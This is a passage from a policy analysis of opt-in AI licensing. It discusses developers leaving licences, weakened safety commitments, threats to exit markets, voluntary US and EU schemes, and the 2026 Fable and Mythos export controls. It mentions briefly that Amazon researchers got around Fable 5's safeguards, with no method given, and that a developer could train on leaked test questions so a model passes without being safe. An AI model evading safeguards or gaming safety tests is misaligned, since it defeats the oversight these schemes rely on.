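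The rule also needs a test for when an older model counts as a new one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has a useful one. It calls for reassessing an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers train it further, releasing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or adding major features. If Calder made such a change after leaving, the changed model should lose its protection.

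### Returning confidential material

Larkfield and its licensor will each hold the other's secrets. Larkfield may have seen the licensor's private test questions, and if it trained its next model on them, the model could pass without being safe. The licence can require Larkfield to delete its copies and have an officer certify the deletion. But nobody can easily check this, so the licensor should also replace any questions Larkfield has seen.

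Larkfield will want its test results and technical documents back. But if the licensor returns everything, it may have no evidence for a complaint during the tail. The authorising body could keep a sealed copy for two years and then destroy it unless a case is open. If Larkfield is switching licensors, the file should go to the new one, which would then have less to learn.

The licence should also settle what former auditors may say. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) would bar the company's outside reviewers from revealing confidential information, such as a model's design or cost, but otherwise leave them free to publish their concerns. A similar clause would stop Larkfield from using its departure to silence auditors who had found a problem.

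### Rejoining

If a former member can rejoin at any time, it can leave for a single risky project. Larkfield could resign, train a model without supervision and rejoin just before release to get the safe harbour. A two-year ban on rejoining would prevent this, but it would also keep out a developer that had left only because Westmoor had left and would return if Westmoor did.

A full audit is a better condition for return than a fixed wait. A returning developer would have to show how it had trained any model it built outside the licensing scheme, and that model would get no protection until it had passed the usual tests. The developer would remain unprotected for injuries from its time outside. A developer that left during an investigation should have to settle the case before it returns.

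### Expulsion

Expulsion from an opt-in regime frees the developer with the worst conduct from most of its duties. If expelled members had no tail obligations, a developer could break the rules on purpose to get expelled and avoid giving notice. FINRA's two-year rule covers firms it expels as well as firms that resign. An AI licence should likewise apply its tail obligations to both, including the duty to finish tests on models already in training.

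A licensor therefore needs penalties that keep the developer in the scheme. Thomas suggests extra testing for a borderline model, closer monitoring for a repeat offender, and large fines and suspensions of released models only for major violations. Most disputes would end in an agreed remedy. An opt-in licensor could also suspend the safe harbour for new models while keeping all the duties in place, though a developer that expected a long suspension might leave.

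The rules should still allow a developer to be expelled for lying to its auditors or refusing to let them in, because other members and the public need to be able to trust the licence. The developer should also lose protection for any older model it lied about. Otherwise it would be no worse off than a member that had resigned honestly.

### Leaving without resigning

A developer can also drop its duties while keeping its licence if the licence only requires it to follow its own safety policy and it remains free to rewrite that policy. Legislatures may find company policies convenient to rely on because they already exist. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety policy, and describes these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

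In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned the policy's most ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

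Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company hadn't felt "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Larkfield reasoned similarly when it followed Westmoor out of the regime. But Anthropic acted in advance, since its policy acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

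The new policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have good safeguards, it will also delay if necessary to match them. But it makes no firm promise for a close race with a careless rival, when a pause would hurt it most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover.

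The revision also added duties, including a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months and outside review of some reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he thought breaking them openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. He is right that openness is better, but a licensor that had granted a safe harbour in return for the old promise would still have lost what it bargained for.

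In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its policy that says it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Its stated reason is that a rival's release can raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards do less to reduce it.

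Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, concluded that the policy as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They may also fail when several companies use them. Suppose Westmoor releases a model that helps attackers, and each of the other four loosens its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than Westmoor's. Each can argue that its own change adds little to a risk that is already high, but attackers then have five weakly protected models to choose from.

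Both companies can change their policies quickly. Anthropic's board must approve a revision after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, but Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, a safety group advises on changes and the chief executive or a delegate decides, although the board can reverse the decision. Requiring a company to give notice before leaving a licence would be of little use if the company could weaken its duties in a day.

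### A clause for weakened commitments

The licence should contain its own copy of the commitments that earned the developer its protection, and a clause along these lines:

> If a developer weakens one of these commitments, or stops meeting it because of another developer's conduct, its duties under the licence stay the same until the licensor approves the change. If it acts on the change without approval, it has given notice of leaving on that day.

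Anthropic's February revision would have triggered this clause, because it turned a promise into a recommendation. OpenAI could use its provision on rivals without changing its policy, so the clause also has to cover what a developer does. Copying the commitments matters because companies spread them over several documents. OpenAI, for example, explains its compliance with the law in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

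Some changes will be hard to classify. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. The old threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" a capable team, while the new one applies only to models that could replace scarce human experts, which is harder to meet. But the new threshold also covers weapons as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far more destructive weapons. A licensor would have to work out which models the change would let through.

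Developers should be able to strengthen a commitment without the licensor's permission. In August 2026, OpenAI was applying tougher safeguards while it rewrote its policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A licensor would have had no reason to delay those safeguards.

The clause could discourage developers from promising much, so the licence should copy only the commitments that the standard requires, not a company's more ambitious goals. The licensor also needs a way to respond when a developer has a careless rival. It could use OpenAI's conditions but make the decision itself, for all members together and for a limited time. If it refuses or doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can leave under the ordinary rules, but the model it is training will still have to pass the tests.

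## Testing a developer's threat to leave a market or a country

If a duty binds everyone, a developer can't escape it by handing back its licence, so it may threaten to stop selling its products in the country or to move away.

Lawmakers who give in to an empty threat weaken the mandatory floor and gain nothing. They also make the opt-in licence less attractive, because developers without a licence then face weaker requirements.

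### How governments and companies respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between a government and a company in *AI regulation* (2025). The government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. The company then complies, withdraws from the market, or evades the rules by moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still supplying customers in the first one. If the company evades the rules, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to conduct abroad.

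| Result | When it is likely |
|---|---|
| No regulation | The government sees little harm, or thinks policing evasion would cost more than it is worth |
| Compliance | Evasion is expensive, or companies expect the government to stop it |
| Some companies comply and others evade | The government can't block all evasion and puts up with the rest |
| Withdrawal | The rules are very burdensome, and evasion is too expensive or likely to fail |

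Evasion is easy for digital products because a company can supply them from anywhere. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law has a broad exception for fair use. European readers could use the service, but European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning. Larkfield would be doing the same thing if it trained its models in a lenient country and kept selling to Europeans online.

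Governments can respond by extending their laws beyond their borders. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to turn over emails stored abroad to the FBI, Congress passed a law in 2018 that requires American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers whose systems affect the EU market. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it isn't clear whether that law covers training outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train elsewhere.

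Other governments make a threat to leave harder to assess because a company can reward a country for being lenient. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and gained well-paid jobs while other EU countries bore some of the costs. But Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can retaliate.

### What it would cost Larkfield to withdraw

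The game identifies the costs that matter but not their size. A regulator can estimate them with a simple test. Withdrawal makes financial sense only if:

cost of complying + harm to products elsewhere > profit from the market

Suppose Larkfield sells $10 billion a year in the EU at a 40% margin, and a new safety law would cost it $100 million a year. If it left, it would give up $4 billion of profit a year to save $100 million. Compliance would have to cost forty times as much before withdrawal made sense.

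The margin should exclude costs that Larkfield would still pay after leaving. Training a model costs the same whether or not Europeans use it, so a developer that reports an overall loss may still make a lot of money in each market.

The harm elsewhere can be larger than the local cost. Suppose the law requires a test that delays every release worldwide, and Larkfield loses 5% of the $12 billion it earns outside the EU. That adds $600 million, but the total of $700 million is still far below $4 billion. Larkfield could also release its models elsewhere first and in the EU later, so the harm can't exceed the cost of keeping two release dates.

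A small country is in a weaker position. If complying costs Larkfield $100 million regardless of how much it sells in a market, it makes sense for the company to leave any market where its sales are below $250 million.

Delaying a single product is different from leaving. Suppose Larkfield has a new assistant that would earn $80 million a year in the EU before compliance costs of $20 million. Rushing the legal and technical work to launch there on the same day as in America would cost an extra $50 million.

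| Larkfield's choice | Profit given up | Cost avoided | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | $4 billion a year | $100 million a year | No |
| Never launch the assistant there | $80 million a year | $20 million a year, plus $50 million once | No |
| Launch it three months late | $20 million | $55 million | Yes |

Larkfield might also withhold the assistant to put pressure on the EU. A year without it would cost Larkfield $60 million after compliance costs. Getting rid of the whole safety law would save Larkfield $100 million a year for five years, so a 30% chance of achieving that would be worth $150 million, more than the year would cost. Leaving the market entirely would lose money even if it were certain to work, because two months away would cost $650 million and Larkfield could save only $500 million.

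### OpenAI's two-day threat

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters the draft would be overregulation. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations". Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

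In between, the European commissioner Thierry Breton said the rules weren't negotiable. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers wouldn't let American companies blackmail them. The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) doubts that OpenAI ever planned to leave a market of more than 500 million people to Google. It also notes that Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, so he didn't oppose all regulation.

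It is reasonable to call Altman's words a threat, although they were conditional and any company would have to leave a market whose law it couldn't obey. He said them while lawmakers were still drafting, and he named changes he wanted, such as a different definition of general-purpose AI. The test suggests the threat was empty. OpenAI had recently made concessions under real pressure, after Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over data protection, and the service returned.

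Companies do sometimes withdraw. Lancieri and colleagues list services that Google and Meta pulled from China, Russia, Spain, Australia and Canada, but the cases differ. In Canada, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram when a law would have made it pay publishers, but it kept both services running. In China the dispute was over censorship, and obeying the censors could have damaged the companies' reputations elsewhere. An ordinary safety test doesn't threaten a developer's reputation abroad in this way, so the China case is weak evidence of how developers would respond to one.

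### Products that reached Europe late

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 large language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, where it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases.

Some of the delays affected only part of a product. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. But European software companies could build on the model from the day of its American release.

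The study found that most of the delays that regulation caused came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as Figueiredo (2026) reported for MLex. Euronews (2026) made a broader claim, attributing the 11% to EU data protection rules. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, though they warned that enforcement might do so later. Their data ended in May 2026, before more of the Act's rules took effect that August.

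Delays also became less common over time. GovAI suggests this happened because developers became more commercial and better at compliance, and because regulators clarified how privacy law applied to language models. If the clarification helped, a regulator can sometimes get products released sooner by explaining its rules, without lowering its standard.

The best-known cases involve large technology companies with many other products to sell. In 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's chatbots had reached Europe 18 months after their American launch, and Google's AI Overviews, which answer search queries directly, came nine months late and to only eight EU countries. In October 2026 Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* listed three more products that had launched in the United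 States but largely not in the EU: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots assistant and Apple's new version of Siri.

The dates of product delays are easier to establish than the reasons for them. A review by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found that Apple's delay was attributed to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the companies say they are being prudent, but many European policymakers think they are delaying products to discredit the rules. Both could be true of the same delay if, for example, a company needs three months to comply but waits six in order to embarrass the regulator.

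### Apple's dispute over Siri AI

Siri AI is the clearest case from 2026. In June, Apple announced that the assistant would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open themselves to competitors, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

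Apple says the regulators' reading of the law would give any company's AI system almost unlimited access to a phone, including the ability to read messages and buy things without constant supervision. According to *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2*, Apple offered an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent and a staged launch over 18 months, and it says the European Commission refused. The Commission responded publicly that the decision not to launch was Apple's alone, according to iDNES.cz's September article *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*.

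*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a "constructive" call on 30 June between Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. But Siri AI wasn't available on EU iPhones when it launched in September, though ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that it was available on British ones. In early November it was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*.

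Europeans have been able to use Siri AI on Macs since September. This supports Apple's account of which law is responsible, because a problem with the AI Act or the GDPR would probably have affected Macs too. It doesn't show whether Apple could have complied sooner. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, believes the company is holding the assistant back so that frustrated customers will press the Commission to give way, according to SMARTmania's *Těšíte se na Siri AI?*. His view is an informed guess. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe without Siri AI, so it can wait whether it is bargaining or struggling to comply.

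Apple's dispute over the Digital Markets Act is less relevant to a safety regulator than its publicity suggests. The Act protects competition, and Apple objects to sharing control of its phones with rivals. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would not require a developer to share control with rivals.

### Warnings that companies would leave California

In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company had to decide whether to leave, and the episode can't show whether the warnings were sincere.

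Newsom's veto may show that warnings of relocation work. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies brought it about by using the innovation race to pressure him. But a governor may worry about slower innovation without believing that any company will move, so the veto isn't proof that he found the threat of relocation convincing.

California couldn't stop Larkfield from moving to Texas. Whether the move would help depends on how the legislature writes the law. If the duties apply to anyone who trains a model in California, Larkfield can escape them by training in Texas. If they apply to anyone who sells a model to Californians, Larkfield would also have to stop selling there to escape them, and the withdrawal test applies again.

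Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. He makes a good case that clear rules can reduce uncertainty, but much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. Rich countries also tend to have both more regulation and more investment, so that correlation doesn't prove that regulation attracts investment. One of the reviews he cites supports a more modest conclusion, that environmental rules have usually had only small effects on competitiveness.

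### Why an American developer would struggle to leave the country

Moving between countries is much harder than moving between states. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily block a frontier developer's departure and probably would.

To escape American control, Larkfield would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including the weights of its models. The president can restrict the chips through the Export Administration Regulations. Shipping Larkfield's own chips to its own building in Canada would still count as an export. The president could also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The law requires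 an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but Redwood Research notes that the government has interpreted this requirement broadly. The president can use either power without a vote in Congress, and people who break either set of rules could go to prison.

Larkfield couldn't leave secretly. A frontier developer would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. Hundreds or thousands of employees would also have to know about the plan. Any bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would risk prosecution.

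If Larkfield left without the chips, it would have to start again. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could also press manufacturers not to sell Larkfield new chips by threatening to cut off the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. Major international banks want to keep doing business in the United States, so Larkfield might struggle even to pay salaries.

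Redwood Research argues convincingly that the government could stop a sudden move. Its prediction that the government would do so is less certain, but a recent use of similar powers makes it more believable. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, although the company wasn't trying to leave.

A slow departure is harder to stop. Larkfield could hire its next thousand researchers in London and build its next data centre in Saudi Arabia, and there might never be a day on which it visibly left. Redwood Research expects the government to react even to a slow departure, and thinks that breaking all ties with American banks and cloud providers would still be very difficult. But officials may find it awkward to forbid an ordinary foreign office or data centre. A slow departure is also a weaker threat, because a plan to be mostly abroad in five years gives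 Larkfield little leverage over a bill that Congress will vote on this spring.

Building data centres abroad would only partly free Larkfield from American control, because it would need replacement chips within a few years and the United States would still have influence over the supply. If Larkfield moved its headquarters but kept renting American data centres, the US government could cut off its access. The more realistic threat is that Larkfield will build its next data centre elsewhere. The government might allow that, and local politicians would still see their areas lose jobs and tax revenue.

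Redwood Research argues that a developer's departure differs from chip exports, so the current administration's fairly relaxed approach to exports might not extend to letting a company leave. When Nvidia sells chips abroad, its profits and jobs stay largely in America, while a departing developer would take them with it. The government can also tighten chip sales later, but it can't easily bring a company back.

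The argument also depends on who wants the regulation. A president who imposed strict duties on Larkfield would have strong reason to stop it from moving abroad to escape them. If Congress imposed them over the president's objections, he might sympathise with Larkfield, but he would probably still dislike losing one of the country's leading AI companies. Larkfield would do better to ask him to enforce the law leniently than to leave.

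### Developers based elsewhere

These powers depend on America's position in chips and finance, which no other country can match. In a summary of their work for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that companies may read the US government's turn against AI regulation in 2025 as an invitation to move to the United States. A European developer could gain investors and computing power by moving. European lawmakers should therefore take a local developer's threat to relocate more seriously than American lawmakers should. They can weaken the threat by applying duties to everyone who sells in the EU, so that a developer that moved would still have to meet them to sell there.

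Washington faces a different problem with Chinese developers because they were never based in the United States, so it can't stop them from leaving. It can restrict their sales, but this does little if a developer gives its model away. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it. Moonshot, also Chinese, offered paid access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later.

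The withdrawal test works badly for models that anyone can download. If Moonshot earned only $5 million a year in a country, it would leave rather than pay $100 million to comply, and people there could still download its model. The regulator would lose its influence over the developer without removing the risk. It would keep some power over the largest models because they need servers to run. For example, a government could impose legal duties on local cloud companies that host Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Small models that run on a personal computer would be much harder to control.

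### When a regulator should give way

When a developer threatens to leave, the regulator should ask for the developer's local sales, the costs it would avoid by leaving and the cost of making a separate local version. The regulator should also ask exactly what the developer would withdraw. A threat to leave Europe calls for a different response from a warning that one assistant will launch there late, and the warning is much more likely to be true.

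The risk of market exit can be a good reason to lower the standard when the market is small, when the duty would damage products elsewhere, or when a developer can move its work and keep its customers. A small country could reduce the cost of compliance by accepting tests that a developer has already done for a larger one. If the problem is a badly worded duty, the regulator should rewrite it. If the developer only needs time, the regulator can review its applications faster or let it launch in stages.

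A delay isn't always a reason to change anything. Van Sparrentak argued in 2023 that if OpenAI couldn't meet basic safety and transparency requirements, its systems weren't fit for the European market. When a product stays off the market because it fails a sensible safety test, the law is working. The regulator should worry more about safe products that companies withhold because nobody can tell them what the law requires.

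### When a standard spreads abroad

A strict law can also raise standards in other countries. A company may follow the strict rule everywhere if that costs less than making two versions of its product. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple's charging port. The EU required USB-C, and Apple adopted it worldwide starting with the iPhone 15, although it could have kept its old port elsewhere.

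Europe's rules changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide but didn't have the same effect on Siri AI. Apple would have had to manufacture two kinds of iPhone to keep the old port outside Europe, but it can switch off an assistant by region. A standard is most likely to spread when the market is too valuable to leave and it is expensive to make separate versions of the product for different regions. It also helps if other governments don't object, because they could insist on their own rules.

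Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread in this way. They expect governments to treat AI as a matter of national security and resist foreign control of it, which would produce a patchwork of national rules with some cooperation between allies. That outcome is plausible for rules on data, chips and what a model may output. But Lancieri and colleagues may be too pessimistic about safety testing, because few governments have a reason to forbid a developer from testing its model more carefully.

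Suppose the EU requires Larkfield to test every model for its ability to help attackers. Larkfield can test its one worldwide model for $100 million or train a separate European model for $1 billion. It will test the worldwide model, so customers in every country will use a tested model. If the test reveals a weakness, though, Larkfield might install a filter only for European users, because varying filters by region costs little. Duties on training and testing a model are therefore more likely to spread to other countries than duties on the finished service.

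If an American opt-in licence required the same test, joining would cost Larkfield little, but the licence would add little. The same is true of a Californian audit for a developer that already pays for one in Illinois.

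## How the voluntary schemes of the United States and the European Union have worked

California removed the legal protection from its opt-in scheme before the scheme had any members, so evidence on voluntary AI safety has to come from other schemes. Between 2023 and 2026, the US government and the European Union set up four schemes that developers could choose whether to join. None is a full opt-in licence, but a developer loses much more by leaving some of them than others.

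| Scheme | What members promise | What they gain | Who checks | How they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight things, including testing, security and public reporting | Goodwill | Nobody | Stop keeping the promises |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Early government access to their most capable models | Help with security, and a say in who gets early access | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Keep the next model to themselves |
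| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Goodwill | An auditor that each company hires | Stop keeping the promises |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Detailed steps for meeting the AI Act | An easier way to show that they obey the Act | The EU's AI Office | Show compliance in another way |

### The 2023 White House commitments

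In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about dangers, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The promises would last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

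The July version of the promises applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which was ambiguous. If "current" meant July 2023, the promises soon covered every leading company's newest model. If it meant the time of each release, a company slightly behind the leader could release models for years without the promises applying to them. The September version avoided this by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

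The White House did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so independently in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

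The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways that fitted the promises. Signing early doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%, while the other six July signatories, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%.

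The companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 11 scored zero on protecting model weights. (Wang and colleagues give the average for model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they describe work out at about 17%.)

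These scores don't measure how often companies kept their promises. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason to keep its methods secret. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling, and Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

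The vague wording of the promises also made them hard to assess. Two researchers scored every question separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, partly because it was hard to say what counted as, for example, "protecting children". A licensor that tried to punish a company for breaking such a promise would face the same difficulty, and the company's lawyers could dispute its interpretation.

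The study can't show whether signing changed anything, because it has no scores from before the promises and doesn't cover any companies that refused to make them. AI companies, unlike the chemical firms that King and Lenox studied, had no legal duty to report figures that would allow such a comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to keep it and, ideally, what they wouldn't have done without it.

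A company could also leave without telling anyone. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments. A company that had dropped a commitment would have looked the same as a company still keeping it.

### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find serious software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the president's order would have made testing mandatory, and a later one provided for 90 days of access. The version he signed on 2 June was voluntary and provided for up to 30 days.

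The scheme partly formalised what developers were already doing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to federal testing in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements.

Under the order, reprinted in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Suppose Larkfield plans to give selected hospitals its model on 1 June and everyone else on 1 August. The 30 days would begin on 2 May, three months before the public release.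 The order doesn't say when the 30 days would begin if Larkfield released the model to everyone at once.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified set of tests. Larkfield can't look up the threshold, so it has to ask. The tests measure only how well a model can attack or defend computers, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists two other ways the scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

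The order offers members little in return. They may see some of the government's test results and work more closely with its security agencies, but they may also have to answer awkward questions about how they designed and trained their models. The order creates no legal rights, so Larkfield would get no safe harbour and no relief from state laws. Larkfield could leave by not submitting its next model.

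On these terms, a developer would join mainly out of public spirit or because it worried about what the government might do otherwise. The order gives developers reason to worry, because its bar on mandatory licensing covers only the testing scheme and another clause preserves the authority agencies already had under other laws. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

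### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that, as Kahn (2026) reported, barred it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. The directive therefore cut off Anthropic's American customers too, although the government hadn't formally restricted them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to identify users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans during a similar ban, so it would have less to fear from one.

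The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a statement from Anthropic reproduced by Figueiredo. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the ban, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other companies' models could also find. It argued that recalling a model for such a narrow weakness would stop almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

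Anthropic had an interest in playing down the weakness, and the government may have known things it didn't share. But the ban came even though the company had spent the weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, for thousands of hours in total.

The two sides then negotiated. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing weeks before, so it had a strong reason to settle quickly. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5.

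The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments.

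### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. It said it had done this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this report and OpenAI's explanation. The delay lasted at least 12 days, and no law required it.

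### Was it licensing in fact?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group that often criticises Trump, argues that the government's actions, taken together, had created a licensing system that was voluntary "in name only". In its view, the government now set the standard, helped to choose the early users and decided when the public could have a model, and the ban on Anthropic's models served as a warning to everyone else to cooperate.

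The government's documents support a narrower account, in which a voluntary testing scheme and a separate emergency happened to occur in the same month. The order describes testing as voluntary and bars any use of the order as a basis for licensing. The government cited national security for the export controls, which applied to two specific models that were already on sale. It lifted the controls after reaching an agreement with the company. OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

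Comparing what happened with a mandatory licence helps to decide between these accounts.

| Feature of a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release | No, Anthropic had already released Fable | Not by law, but OpenAI waited |
| Legal power to refuse | Yes, for foreign users | Probably, through the same export controls |
| Conditions attached to approval | Yes, including for future models | A small group of early users, known to the government |
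| Power to withdraw approval | Yes, in Lutnick's letter | Probably, through the same export controls |

The claim that Anthropic was in effect licensed is fairly strong from 30 June onwards. The company had accepted continuing duties in return for permission to sell its models abroad, and the government could withdraw that permission. Although the terms were in a letter to one company instead of a statute, Anthropic's participation can't sensibly be called voluntary.

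The case that OpenAI acted under pressure is weaker. The government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks before OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, and OpenAI probably had that in mind. But it had also been calling for compulsory federal testing, so it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. We would learn more if a developer openly refused a request and released its model on time. If it faced no consequences, the scheme would look voluntary.

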